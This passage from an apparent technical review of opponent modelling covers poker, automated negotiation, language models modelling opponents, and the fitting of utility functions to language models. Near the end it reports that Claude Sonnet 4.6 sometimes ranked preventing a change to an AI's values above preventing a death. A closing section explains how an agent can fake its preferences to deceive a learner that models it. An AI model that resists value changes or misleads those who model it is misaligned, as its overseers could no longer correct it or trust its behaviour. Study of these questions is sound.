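Bayesian best response, a method from 2005, deals with this by drawing a small number of complete strategies at random before the match. During play, it updates the probability of each strategy and models the opponent as their weighted average. Ganzfried proved that this can fail even against an opponent who never changes strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50% of the time, no average of them can exceed 50% either.

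The method can also fail when some average of the samples matches the opponent exactly. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the samples are:

| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Giving each sample a weight of one-third would reproduce the opponent's strategy. But as moves accumulate, Bayes' rule concentrates the weight on the single sample that best explains them. One rock, one paper and one scissors together have a probability of $0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.032$ under A, 0.018 under B and 0.030 under C. After 300 rounds with 100 of each move, A is more than 600 times as probable as C, and B's probability is negligible. The modeller then plays scissors every round, expecting to earn 0.2 a round. It earns 0 on average, and would lose 1 a round if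 the opponent switched to rock.

Ganzfried's remedy is to search all possible strategies for the most probable one, given the prior and the hands so far. The program represents a strategy by the probabilities of complete sequences of actions. When the opponent folds, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences for each card the opponent might have held. In this form, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so a program that keeps improving its estimate in small steps will approach the most probable strategy.

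The estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy only if the player keeps collecting enough evidence to tell all the possible strategies apart. Playing a best response may not produce that evidence. For example, if the best response is always to bet, the player never finds out what the opponent would do after a check. The player may therefore have to make some less profitable moves to learn from the opponent's replies.

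Ganzfried tested the method on Kuhn poker, a game played with only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in $1 and receives a card, and there is at most one further bet of $1. The program played first, for 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents with fixed strategies. By the end, the method was earning 57.3 cents a hand, compared with 55.7 cents for Bayesian best response with ten samples. A player who knew the opponent's exact strategy would have earned 57.6 cents. Even the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned only 17.3 cents.

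The older method's failure to converge therefore cost only 1.6 cents a hand, while not modelling the opponent cost about 40 cents. These opponents chose their strategies at random, so the advantage over equilibrium play would probably be much smaller against good players. All the modelling methods also started with the correct distribution of opponents, and they beat equilibrium play from the first hand, before they had any information about the individual opponent.

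### Estimating what a negotiator wants

In a negotiation, the other side's payoffs are usually private too. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, describe the standard way for a program to represent them. A deal $\omega$ settles several issues, such as price and delivery date, and its utility is

$$u(\omega) = w_1 e_1(\omega_1) + w_2 e_2(\omega_2) + \dots + w_n e_n(\omega_n)$$

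Here $e_i$ is the score for the outcome on issue $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the importance of that issue. The weights add up to 1. This form can't represent someone who cares about one issue only if another turns out a certain way, such as a landlord who cares about the length of a lease only when the rent is low.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating a monthly rent of $900, $1,000 or $1,100 and a lease of one, two or three years. The landlord wants a high rent and a long lease, and the tenant wants the opposite. Each scores their favourite option on an issue at 1, the middle option at 0.5 and the worst at 0. The landlord puts a weight of 0.7 on the lease and 0.3 on the rent, while the tenant puts 0.2 on the lease and 0.8 on the rent. If they don't know each other's weights, they may well settle in the middle on both issues, although another deal is better for both:

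| Deal | Landlord's utility | Tenant's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for two years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $900 for three years | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The tenant can look for this deal by estimating the landlord's weights from past offers. Frequency methods assume that a negotiator holds firm on the issues that matter most to them. In a simple version, the tenant gives both issues a weight of 0.5, adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time it stays the same between offers, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the landlord makes five offers, all for three years, with rents of $1,100, $1,000, $1,100, $1,000 and $1,100. The lease length never changes, so its weight rises to 0.9, while the weight for rent stays at 0.5. After rescaling, the weights are 0.64 for lease length and 0.36 for rent, which are close to the landlord's true weights.

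The method also assumes that a negotiator proposes preferred options more often. The landlord asked for $1,100 three times, $1,000 twice and $900 never, so the tenant can score these rents at 1, 0.67 and 0. Two-year leases never came up, so the tenant has to guess how the landlord would score one. If the tenant guesses 0.5, the middle deal has an estimated utility of $0.36 \times 0.67 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.56$ for the landlord. Three years at $900 scores 0.64, so the tenant proposes that.

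The Bayesian method starts with a list of possible utility functions and updates their probabilities after each offer. To do this, it needs to know how good an offer the landlord would be asking for at that stage. Many negotiating programs aim for a utility that falls with time, for example

$$\text{target}(t) = 1 - t^{1/c}$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the available time that has passed and $c$ sets how quickly the program concedes. If $c$ is 1, the target falls at a steady rate. A lower value means holding out until near the deadline, and a higher one means giving way early.

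### When the other side concedes differently

Suppose a tenth of the time has passed and the landlord offers $1,000 for three years. The tenant is considering two hypotheses about the landlord's weights. If they are 0.7 for the lease and 0.3 for the rent, the offer is worth 0.85 to the landlord. If they are reversed, it is worth 0.65. A landlord who concedes steadily would be aiming for 0.9 at this point, so the first hypothesis fits better. If the landlord's offers miss the target by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, this offer is about 20 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

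But a landlord in a hurry, with $c = 2$, would by now be aiming for only 0.68, which makes the same offer nearly four times as probable under the second hypothesis. If the tenant wrongly assumes steady concessions and proposes $900 for three years, this landlord values the deal at 0.3, less than the 0.5 from meeting in the middle.

The tenant could treat the landlord's speed of concession as another unknown, but this multiplies the number of hypotheses, which is often already large. Three possible sets of preferences on each of ten issues give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations, even without different concession speeds.

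Frequency methods don't need a concession schedule, but they fail in other ways. If the landlord keeps repeating the same offer, neither issue changes, and the estimated weights stay equal however unequal the real ones are. Some methods assume that the first offer is the negotiator's favourite deal. That may not hold for a program like IAMcrazyHaggler, which picks its first offer at random, as Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues note in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*.

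The tenant also can't use the weights to work out the worst deal the landlord would accept, which negotiation researchers call the reservation value. The usual methods for estimating it assume that a negotiator concedes until close to this value as the deadline approaches. In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues found such methods only for negotiations over a single issue, such as price, and all of the methods relied on strong assumptions about the other side's strategy.

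Competition results suggest that these problems can outweigh the benefits of modelling. In the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, the top three programs didn't model their opponents, though some lower-ranked programs did. Baarslag and colleagues suggest two reasons. An inaccurate model can lead a program to keep making offers that the other side dislikes, and updating the model takes time that could be spent trying out offers. Bayesian models are usually much slower than frequency models. The original Bayesian model couldn't handle more than about 1,000 possible deals, whereas one of Baarslag and colleagues' scenarios had 188,160.

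A competition compares whole programs, so the winners may have been better at deciding when to concede rather than at modeling their opponents. To compare opponent models fairly, researchers have to put them into otherwise identical programs. According to the survey, most published methods can't be compared because researchers tested them in different settings and measured success in different ways.

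A negotiator can limit the damage from a bad model by using it only to choose between offers they value about equally. For example, a tenant who is equally happy with two offers can propose the one the landlord seems to prefer. If the model is wrong, the landlord may reject the offer, but the tenant hasn't given anything extra away.

### Language models that rehearse a negotiation

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether modelling an opponent helps language models negotiate with it repeatedly. In one game, a buyer with a budget of 63 bargained with a seller whose costs were 43, so a deal split a gain of 20 between them. In the other, two sides traded two resources. One side held 25 units of the first, which it valued at 0.5 each, and 5 units of the second, which it valued at 2.5 each. The other side's holdings and values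 were reversed, so both could gain by trading.

Two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 consecutive rounds of the buyer-seller game with access to the record of earlier rounds. In most pairings, the results hardly improved from the first five rounds to the last five.

Liu and colleagues then added an explicit opponent model. At each turn, the negotiator came up with five strategies and drafted a message for each. The program simulated the rest of the conversation for each draft, with a language model given the earlier negotiations playing the opponent, and sent the draft with the best simulated result. When the opponent's reply was uncertain, the model was instructed to assume the outcome that favoured the negotiator, which encouraged the negotiator to explore. The method adapts fictitious play, so it predicts the opponent's average past behaviour without estimating a utility function.

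The table gives the improvement in score over the same language model without any of these additions. The figure in brackets is for the best of the four alternative methods (three for Llama) compared.

| Negotiator | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 (2.0) | 2.8 (2.8) | 30.7 (28.0) | 1.9 (1.6) |
| Qwen3 | 10.0 (4.1) | 18.5 (18.1) | 9.0 (2.0) | 29.7 (26.1) |
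| Llama 3.3 | 4.8 (0.3) | 14.7 (10.6) | 13.3 (6.0) | 6.1 (10.3) |

Opponent simulation came first in 11 of the 12 cases, but often by less than the stated margin of error. Not all of the improvement came from simulation. One alternative asked a language model to read the same history and pick the best draft without simulating any replies. As a seller, Qwen3 gained 18.1 with this method and 18.5 with simulation, so simulation added almost nothing. As a buyer, it gained 4.1 without simulation and 10.0 with it, which suggests that simulating replies did help there. Each result is an average of only ten runs, and these language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

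Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much errors in the opponent model can affect the predicted payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the prediction is off by no more than the sum of the model's errors at each of the opponent's remaining turns. For example, if the opponent has five turns left and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.02 at each, the predicted payoff is off by at most 0.1. This guarantee requires the model to be that accurate in every situation that could arise, including those that never came up in earlier negotiations.

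Negotiators have no equivalent of the safe equilibrium strategy in two-player poker. Liu and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best against every opponent in the negotiation games they studied. In their proof, the opponent accepts a reasonable offer only if it comes with the message the negotiator is least likely to send. Nobody bargains like this, but milder versions are common, such as a buyer who walks away after an insult.

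### Racing for food in the fog

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, due to appear at a conference in May 2027, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied when it helps to predict an opponent's goal. Two players raced for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and whoever reached a piece first scored a point. The players could see only two squares in thick fog and five in thin fog.

One program learned by trial and error from its observations. Another also had a neural network that predicted the opponent's likely destinations and marked them on a map. Petran and Edelkamp trained this network on finished games, labelling each moment with the food that the opponent reached next.

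Both programs trained against a greedy opponent that headed for the nearest food and gave up on it if the learner seemed closer. They also faced two opponents they hadn't trained against. One picked food at random and stuck with its choice. The other, a tracker, could see through the fog and tried to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner did. The results below show how many more points per game the program with the opponent model scored than the other program. They come from a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food and the more reliable of two training methods. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the model's predictions after training.

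| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | Advantage without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random choice | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random choice | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predicting the opponent's goal helped against players that were simply after food, but hardly at all against the tracker. The tracker's target depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows. On a second map, with five pieces of food close together, the model added at most 0.23 points against the greedy opponent in cases where the ordinary program had learned to play well. Losing a race there mattered little because there was more food nearby.

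With the less reliable training method, the ordinary program often failed to learn properly, while the one with the opponent model always learned properly. Much of that advantage remained when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the model's predictions, so the model had helped the program learn a better strategy, even if the program no longer used it during play.

These results come from three training runs per setting, and several differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For example, the advantage of 0.31 has a standard deviation of 0.31. Blanking out the predictions also gives the program an input that was absent from its training, which could hurt its play for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

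The comparison also favoured the program with the opponent model, because its predictions drew on up to 50 past observations that the ordinary program didn't have. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both programs a map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the opponent model's advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 points in thin fog, averaged over the two training methods. In thick fog it fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

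## Language models as modellers and as the modelled

Petran and Edelkamp gave their program a separate neural network for predicting where its opponent was heading. Rabinowitz and colleagues had built a network of this kind, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It learned to predict agents from records of their behaviour. "Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Large language models have no component designed for this, but they can often answer questions about what a character in a story believes. In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson point out that small changes to a story can alter the answers, and that a model may have learned only the usual pattern of such questions. They therefore tested language models in a game, where the opponent reacts.

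### Hide-and-seek against an opponent with known beliefs

The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse, as in matching pennies. A match lasted 50 rounds, and each language model played 20 matches against each opponent in each role.

The opponents were computer programs. Three of them reasoned about the other player. The simplest learned how often the other player chose each place, the next assumed that the other player was learning about it in this way, and the third reasoned one level higher. Three other programs had no beliefs about the other player. One of these repeated any choice that had just won and dropped any that had just lost.

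Before every round, Xie and colleagues could read two numbers from a reasoning opponent's program: the probability that it would choose each place, and its prediction of what the language model would do. They could therefore separately score the points won, the language model's forecast of the opponent's action, and its report of what the opponent believed. They measured errors in the forecast and the report as the average squared difference from the true probability, and compared them with the error of always answering 50%.

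A player can score well even if it forecasts its opponent's moves poorly. If the opponent will go left with probability 0.9, a seeker who estimates that probability at 0.55 and one who estimates it at 0.9 will both go left. They win equally often, although the first seeker's estimate has a squared error of 0.12 and the second's has none.

In the main result, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) from six recorded matches when it first had to infer the opponent's belief from the history of play. When the researchers gave it the opponent's true belief, it chose the best action in 52 (96.3%). Guessing would get about 27 right, so the beliefs GPT-5.4 inferred were only a modest help.

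Supplying the belief makes the rest of the problem easy, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A hider who expects the seeker to look on the left will probably go right, so a seeker who knows what the hider expects needs only that one rule. The experiment still shows that the difficulty lies in inferring the belief, because GPT-5.4 could also carry out the opponent's calculations. Given the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, it computed the opponent's action probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. It struggled when it had to infer the beliefs from play without knowing the rules. In a larger test with 24 matches, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%.

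Ten rounds of play contained usable information about the opponent, at least for a predictor trained on similar matches. The researchers trained a small predictor this way, and it forecast the opponent's actions with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4 given the same histories.

Training can raise a model's score without correcting its beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to give the best reply to the opponent's next move. Against the most sophisticated opponent in its training, its average result rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, which also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles too. But its belief reports on six short histories had an error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have got by always answering 50%. The gains in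 play also did not carry over reliably to new opponents. The first version lost 14.7 points a match as hider against GPT-5.4.

Training Qwen directly on the opponent's probabilities produced good forecasts as long as the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. Without that description, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error by about a third, though forecasts of the simplest opponent got worse.

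### Predicting first

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found a similar gap between earnings and predictions, using data from August to October 2025. Their language models played an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, while a computer program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. In one condition, the model had to predict the employer's choice before making its own:

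| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

All three earned far more when they predicted first, including the two whose predictions were no better than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models harder for the employer to predict.

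Sohail and colleagues fitted several theories of learning to the players' choices and concluded that language models showed clear signs of reasoning about the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of three different levels and outperformed human players. In the inspection game, its earnings did not differ significantly from those of 67 people. Xie and colleagues would interpret these results more cautiously, because they argue that fitting theories to choices only ranks the theories tested and need not identify what the language model is computing. The same objection applies to Bayesian updating when every candidate is wrong.

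### Poker players who keep notes

In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played 20 sessions of Texas hold'em, each 100 hands long. In half of the sessions, the players could keep notes between hands. They soon wrote things like "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", and some wrote about how an opponent had adapted to them. Players without notes never got beyond the lowest grade on the researchers' scale of opponent modelling.

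That difference is less informative than it looks, because the groups differed in their instructions as well as their memory. One group was invited to write notes and the other was forbidden to. Language models also did the grading. Checking whether the notes were accurate is more useful. Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, a result chance could produce. The more emphatic descriptions tended to concern players who differed more from the average. However, all three players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

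The notes seem to have affected play. Players with notes followed a standard tight and aggressive strategy 67% of the time before the first shared cards were dealt, compared with 79% for players without them. Because either everyone at a table had notes or nobody did, the experiment couldn't show whether keeping notes wins chips.

### Being told the opponent's program, or recovering it

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new two-player betting games so that language models could not have memorised the solutions. In one experiment, the opponent was a fixed program that another language model had written. On identical deals, players who got a description of the program's strategy along with the rules did better than those who did not, by an average of 0.72 chips a game (uncertainty range 0.19 to 1.30).

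For five of the games the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. On a scale where the worst response scores 0 and the best scores 1, the players did as follows:

| Model | Program hidden | Program disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models could exploit an opponent almost perfectly once they knew its strategy, which is consistent with the hide-and-seek result for supplied beliefs. But each match was a single deal and the players had no memory of earlier matches, so those in the hidden condition had almost no evidence to learn from. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could infer its opponent's strategy over repeated play.

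A language model also graded 9,778 written records of the players' reasoning. Reasoning about hidden cards and planning ahead were associated with higher winnings in the games that most required them, but reasoning about the opponent was not. Like Libratus, the best models did well without it. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the tournament in September 2026, faced equilibrium opponents in the smaller games, and 99.1% of its decisions did not reduce its expected winnings.

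*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) gave a language model a much longer look at its opponent and asked it to reconstruct the program behind the opponent's play. The test used 75 hidden programs from five games, including poker and a contest between snakes. In each of five rounds, the model saw 20 matches and could write up to five programs to play against the hidden one and provoke revealing moves. It then submitted its reconstruction, and the researchers compared its actions with the hidden program's in the same situations. In poker, if the hidden program bet 100 chips, betting 90 counted as a small error and folding as a large one.

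The score is the proportion of a simple starting program's error that the reconstruction removes:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

Here $D_0$ is the starting program's average error and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest error in any round. GPT-5 removed 72% of the starting error, and GPT-oss-120b, the weakest of twelve models, removed 34%. Using the best round overstates how well every model did, because on 16% to 55% of its targets, each model's final reconstruction was worse than an earlier one. The tools also matter. GPT-5.5 had an average error of 0.15 with a minimal set of tools and little reasoning, and 0.08 with OpenAI's own coding software and more reasoning.

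Designing opponents to probe the target helped only some of the models. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its average error from 0.26 to 0.20 this way, while GPT-5.4-mini did not improve on average. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls so that it would survive long enough to encounter the target in many situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still.

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether an imperfect reconstruction is good enough to win with. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, working from the rules alone, the reconstructed program, or the target's real code. All five won least often with only the rules, more often with the reconstruction, and most often with the real code. Models that did badly with only the rules gained the most from the extra information, because the stronger ones found good strategies by trial and error anyway. The targets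 never adapted or concealed anything, which made them the easiest kind of opponent to reconstruct.

### Actions are easier to test than goals

None of these experiments required a language model to find out what its opponent wanted. The rules of hide-and-seek, the betting games, Sohail and colleagues' games and the poker sessions specify both players' payoffs, so the players had to infer beliefs or habits instead. *RevengeBench* scored only actions, and a reconstruction can copy a program's moves without representing any goal.

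Players have hidden goals in Secret Mafia, one of four games in a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Six players receive secret roles. The mafia want to eliminate the villagers, who vote each day on whom to expel. Working out another player's role, which is a type in Harsanyi's sense, therefore means working out their utility function. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the May report by the competition's organisers and participants, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents ranged from small fine-tuned models to elaborate systems with memory.

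Secret Mafia also had the least trustworthy ranking. Many agents broke the rules, for instance by making invalid moves, and a few models made an unusually large share of the errors. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking by surviving other players' mistakes. The rankings for Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly divide troops between battlefields, and for the repeated prisoner's dilemma were easier to interpret, but the payoffs in both games are public. In 2026, the clearest evidence on language models as modellers therefore concerned actions and beliefs, and there was little on whether they can infer an unknown objective from play.

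### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Other agents increasingly have to predict what language models will do, which would be easier if each model had one stable utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to fit such a function to each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and presented them in pairs. The model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in the opposite order and pooled the answers.

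They then gave every outcome $x$ a utility that varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the means by the combined noise:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. This is close to the quantal response model, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise instead of a single rationality parameter applying to all of them.

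Larger models had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise choices among three outcomes are circular, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

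If a model always picks the first option, pooling the two orders of each question makes it choose each outcome half the time, and the fit describes it as indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) instead treats a choice that flips with the order of the options as a response to "surface form" rather than a preference. The two readings are equivalent for predicting pooled answers. But when the question is asked once, in one order, the first reading gives each outcome a 50% chance, even though the model is certain to pick the first option.

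A utility function also requires more than the absence of cycles among pairs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out further conditions for reading a model's probabilities as stable preferences. One is that adding an irrelevant third option should not change the odds between the first two. A language model's architecture does not guarantee this, so researchers have to test it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes another check, in which the researcher varies one property of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in steps. A model that prefers a small improvement to none should not rank a larger one below both.

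### The same question inside a different task

Preferences can be coherent within each measurement and still differ between measurements. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (June 2026) tested this by having five language models choose between the same 50 outcomes as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Each model made 122,500 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

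The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings. The rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, and saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. The order changed more within categories. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In one of the stranger results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it wrote school essays. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three settings.

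The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied most across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure compares the two most extreme estimates, and a typical pair of settings differed by a factor of 1.55. It also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero in every setting, so if a model's view of "no change" shifted, all its exchange rates shifted too. The ratios are especially unstable for outcomes with utilities close to zero.

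Ordinary rewording had much less effect. In a related experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as having "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task altered the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output, which is about what chance alone would produce. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' checks, in which the preferences stayed consistent across translation into seven languages, different option labels and unrelated text before the question. The two teams disagree mainly about whether those checks were the right ones.

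Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence increases with scale. A more capable model may be better both at answering consistently within a task and at identifying which task it is doing.

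Other studies differ on how common the instability is. *Temporal Preference Concepts* had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one scenario to another, while others barely changed. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which found that choices depended substantially on who was asking and how. Many researchers have also found that telling a model to play a character changes the values it expresses, but this is weak evidence against stable preferences because playing a character doesn't mean adopting its values.

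A similar defence is available against the results on writing tasks. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she has. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. One could also keep the single utility function by including the task in each outcome's description, so that "a life saved, in a news article" and "a life saved, in a school essay" count as different outcomes. This always works, but the function then can't predict preferences in a task that nobody has measured.

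Mazeika and colleagues treat the inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) argues instead that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, after controlling for the order, wording and labels of the options. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Every ranking is consistent, but the pooled choices form a cycle, so no single utility function fits them.

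The rarity of cycles in large models is evidence against mixtures like that one, but not against mixtures in general. A model that ranks A over B over C 60% of the time and reverses the order otherwise never produces a cycle in its majority choices, so it looks like a single agent with a mild, noisy preference for A. If the task determines which ranking the model uses, a modeller who knew the task could predict nearly every choice, whereas predictions from the pooled estimate would be wrong 40% of the time.

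### From stated preferences to behaviour in games

The questionnaires record what a model says it would choose when nothing depends on the answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models. The researchers fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method, and each of the 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then gave the models a competitive task and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won, varying whether the model had ranked that outcome highly. If the fitted utilities worked like a person's desires, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. The paper instead reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

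This means a modeller can't assume that a ranking which predicts answers to "A or B?" will also predict effort. The preferences could still be real. A conscientious employee does equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, and companies train language models to do every task well.

In most games the problem hardly arises, because the prompt supplies the goal. Shadarevian and colleagues told their players to maximise chips, so an opponent could safely assume that they were trying to. GPT-5.4's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as pet parrots, don't affect how it bets.

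A fitted utility function matters more when the instructions leave the model to weigh things itself, as when a landlord tells a program to find a good tenant on reasonable terms. The modeller then needs to know how much rent the program would give up for a longer lease, and this kind of exchange rate is what varied most between tasks. In the earlier negotiation, the landlord put a weight of 0.7 on the lease and 0.3 on the rent, a ratio of 2.33. If a change of setting divided that ratio by 2.47, the weights would become about 0.49 and 0.51. Three years at $900 would then be worth 0.49 to the landlord, slightly less than the 0.5 from meeting in the middle, so the tenant's proposal would fail. The tenant would do better to estimate the weights from the program's offers in this negotiation than from its answers to a questionnaire.

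## Agents that mislead those who model them

A tenant who estimates a landlord's priorities from past offers assumes the offers are sincere. A landlord who knows this can mislead the tenant about her preferences even though they stay the same. She can hold out on the rent, which matters little to her, and then give way on it in exchange for the three-year lease she wanted all along.

### A follower with false preferences

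The effect is easiest to calculate in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. In this example, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players moved at the same time, the leader would play up, which gives it 1 more than down whatever the follower does. The follower would play left, so the leader would get 2 and the follower 1.

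The leader can do better by committing to a mixture. If it plays up with probability $x$, the follower expects $x$ from going left and $1 - x$ from going right, so it goes right as long as $x$ is no more than one half. The leader then gets $3 + x$. It therefore chooses $x = 0.5$, and the players average 3.5 and 0.5. (At exactly one half the follower is indifferent. Game theorists usually assume that it then does what the leader prefers, because the leader could win it over by playing up very slightly less often.)

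To find this mixture, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs. If it tries to learn them by testing different strategies, the follower can respond with left every time. The leader then concludes that the follower always prefers left, expects to get $1 + x$, and plays up. The leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1, so the follower doubles its payoff and the leader loses the benefit of moving first.

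The follower behaves exactly as an agent that really preferred left would, so its actions never contradict the pretence. Once the leader has settled on up, the follower really does prefer left, so later play doesn't reveal the deception. The follower loses points by pretending only while the leader is still learning. If the leader tests it by playing down ten times, the follower gives up 10 points by going left. It then earns 0.5 points a round more than an honest follower would, so it needs 20 further rounds to recover the loss.

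### How far a follower can go

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that a follower can induce an outcome by faking its payoffs if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin value. This is the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds.

In the game above, the leader's maximin is 2, which it gets by playing up. The follower can therefore also induce down-right, which gives the leader 3 and the follower 1. To do so, the follower acts as if up-left were worth 1 to it and every other outcome 0. If the leader might play up, the follower goes left, and the leader gets at most 2. If the leader commits to down, the follower claims to be indifferent and goes right. The leader therefore chooses down, and the follower gets its full payoff of 1 while the leader loses much less than before.

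The gains can be much larger. In one of Birmpas and colleagues' examples, deception raises the follower's payoff from 0.01 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.99 to 0.

A leader cannot protect itself from a deceptive follower by checking whether the follower's responses fit a fixed set of payoffs, the way economists test a shopper's purchases for consistency. Birmpas and colleagues showed that a follower whose responses fit a single payoff table perfectly can induce every outcome available to a follower that responds in any way at all, including ways that no payoffs could explain. An efficient algorithm can find that table. However, the follower needs to know the leader's payoffs, and the leader in this model takes every response at face value.

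### Making a lie expensive to keep up

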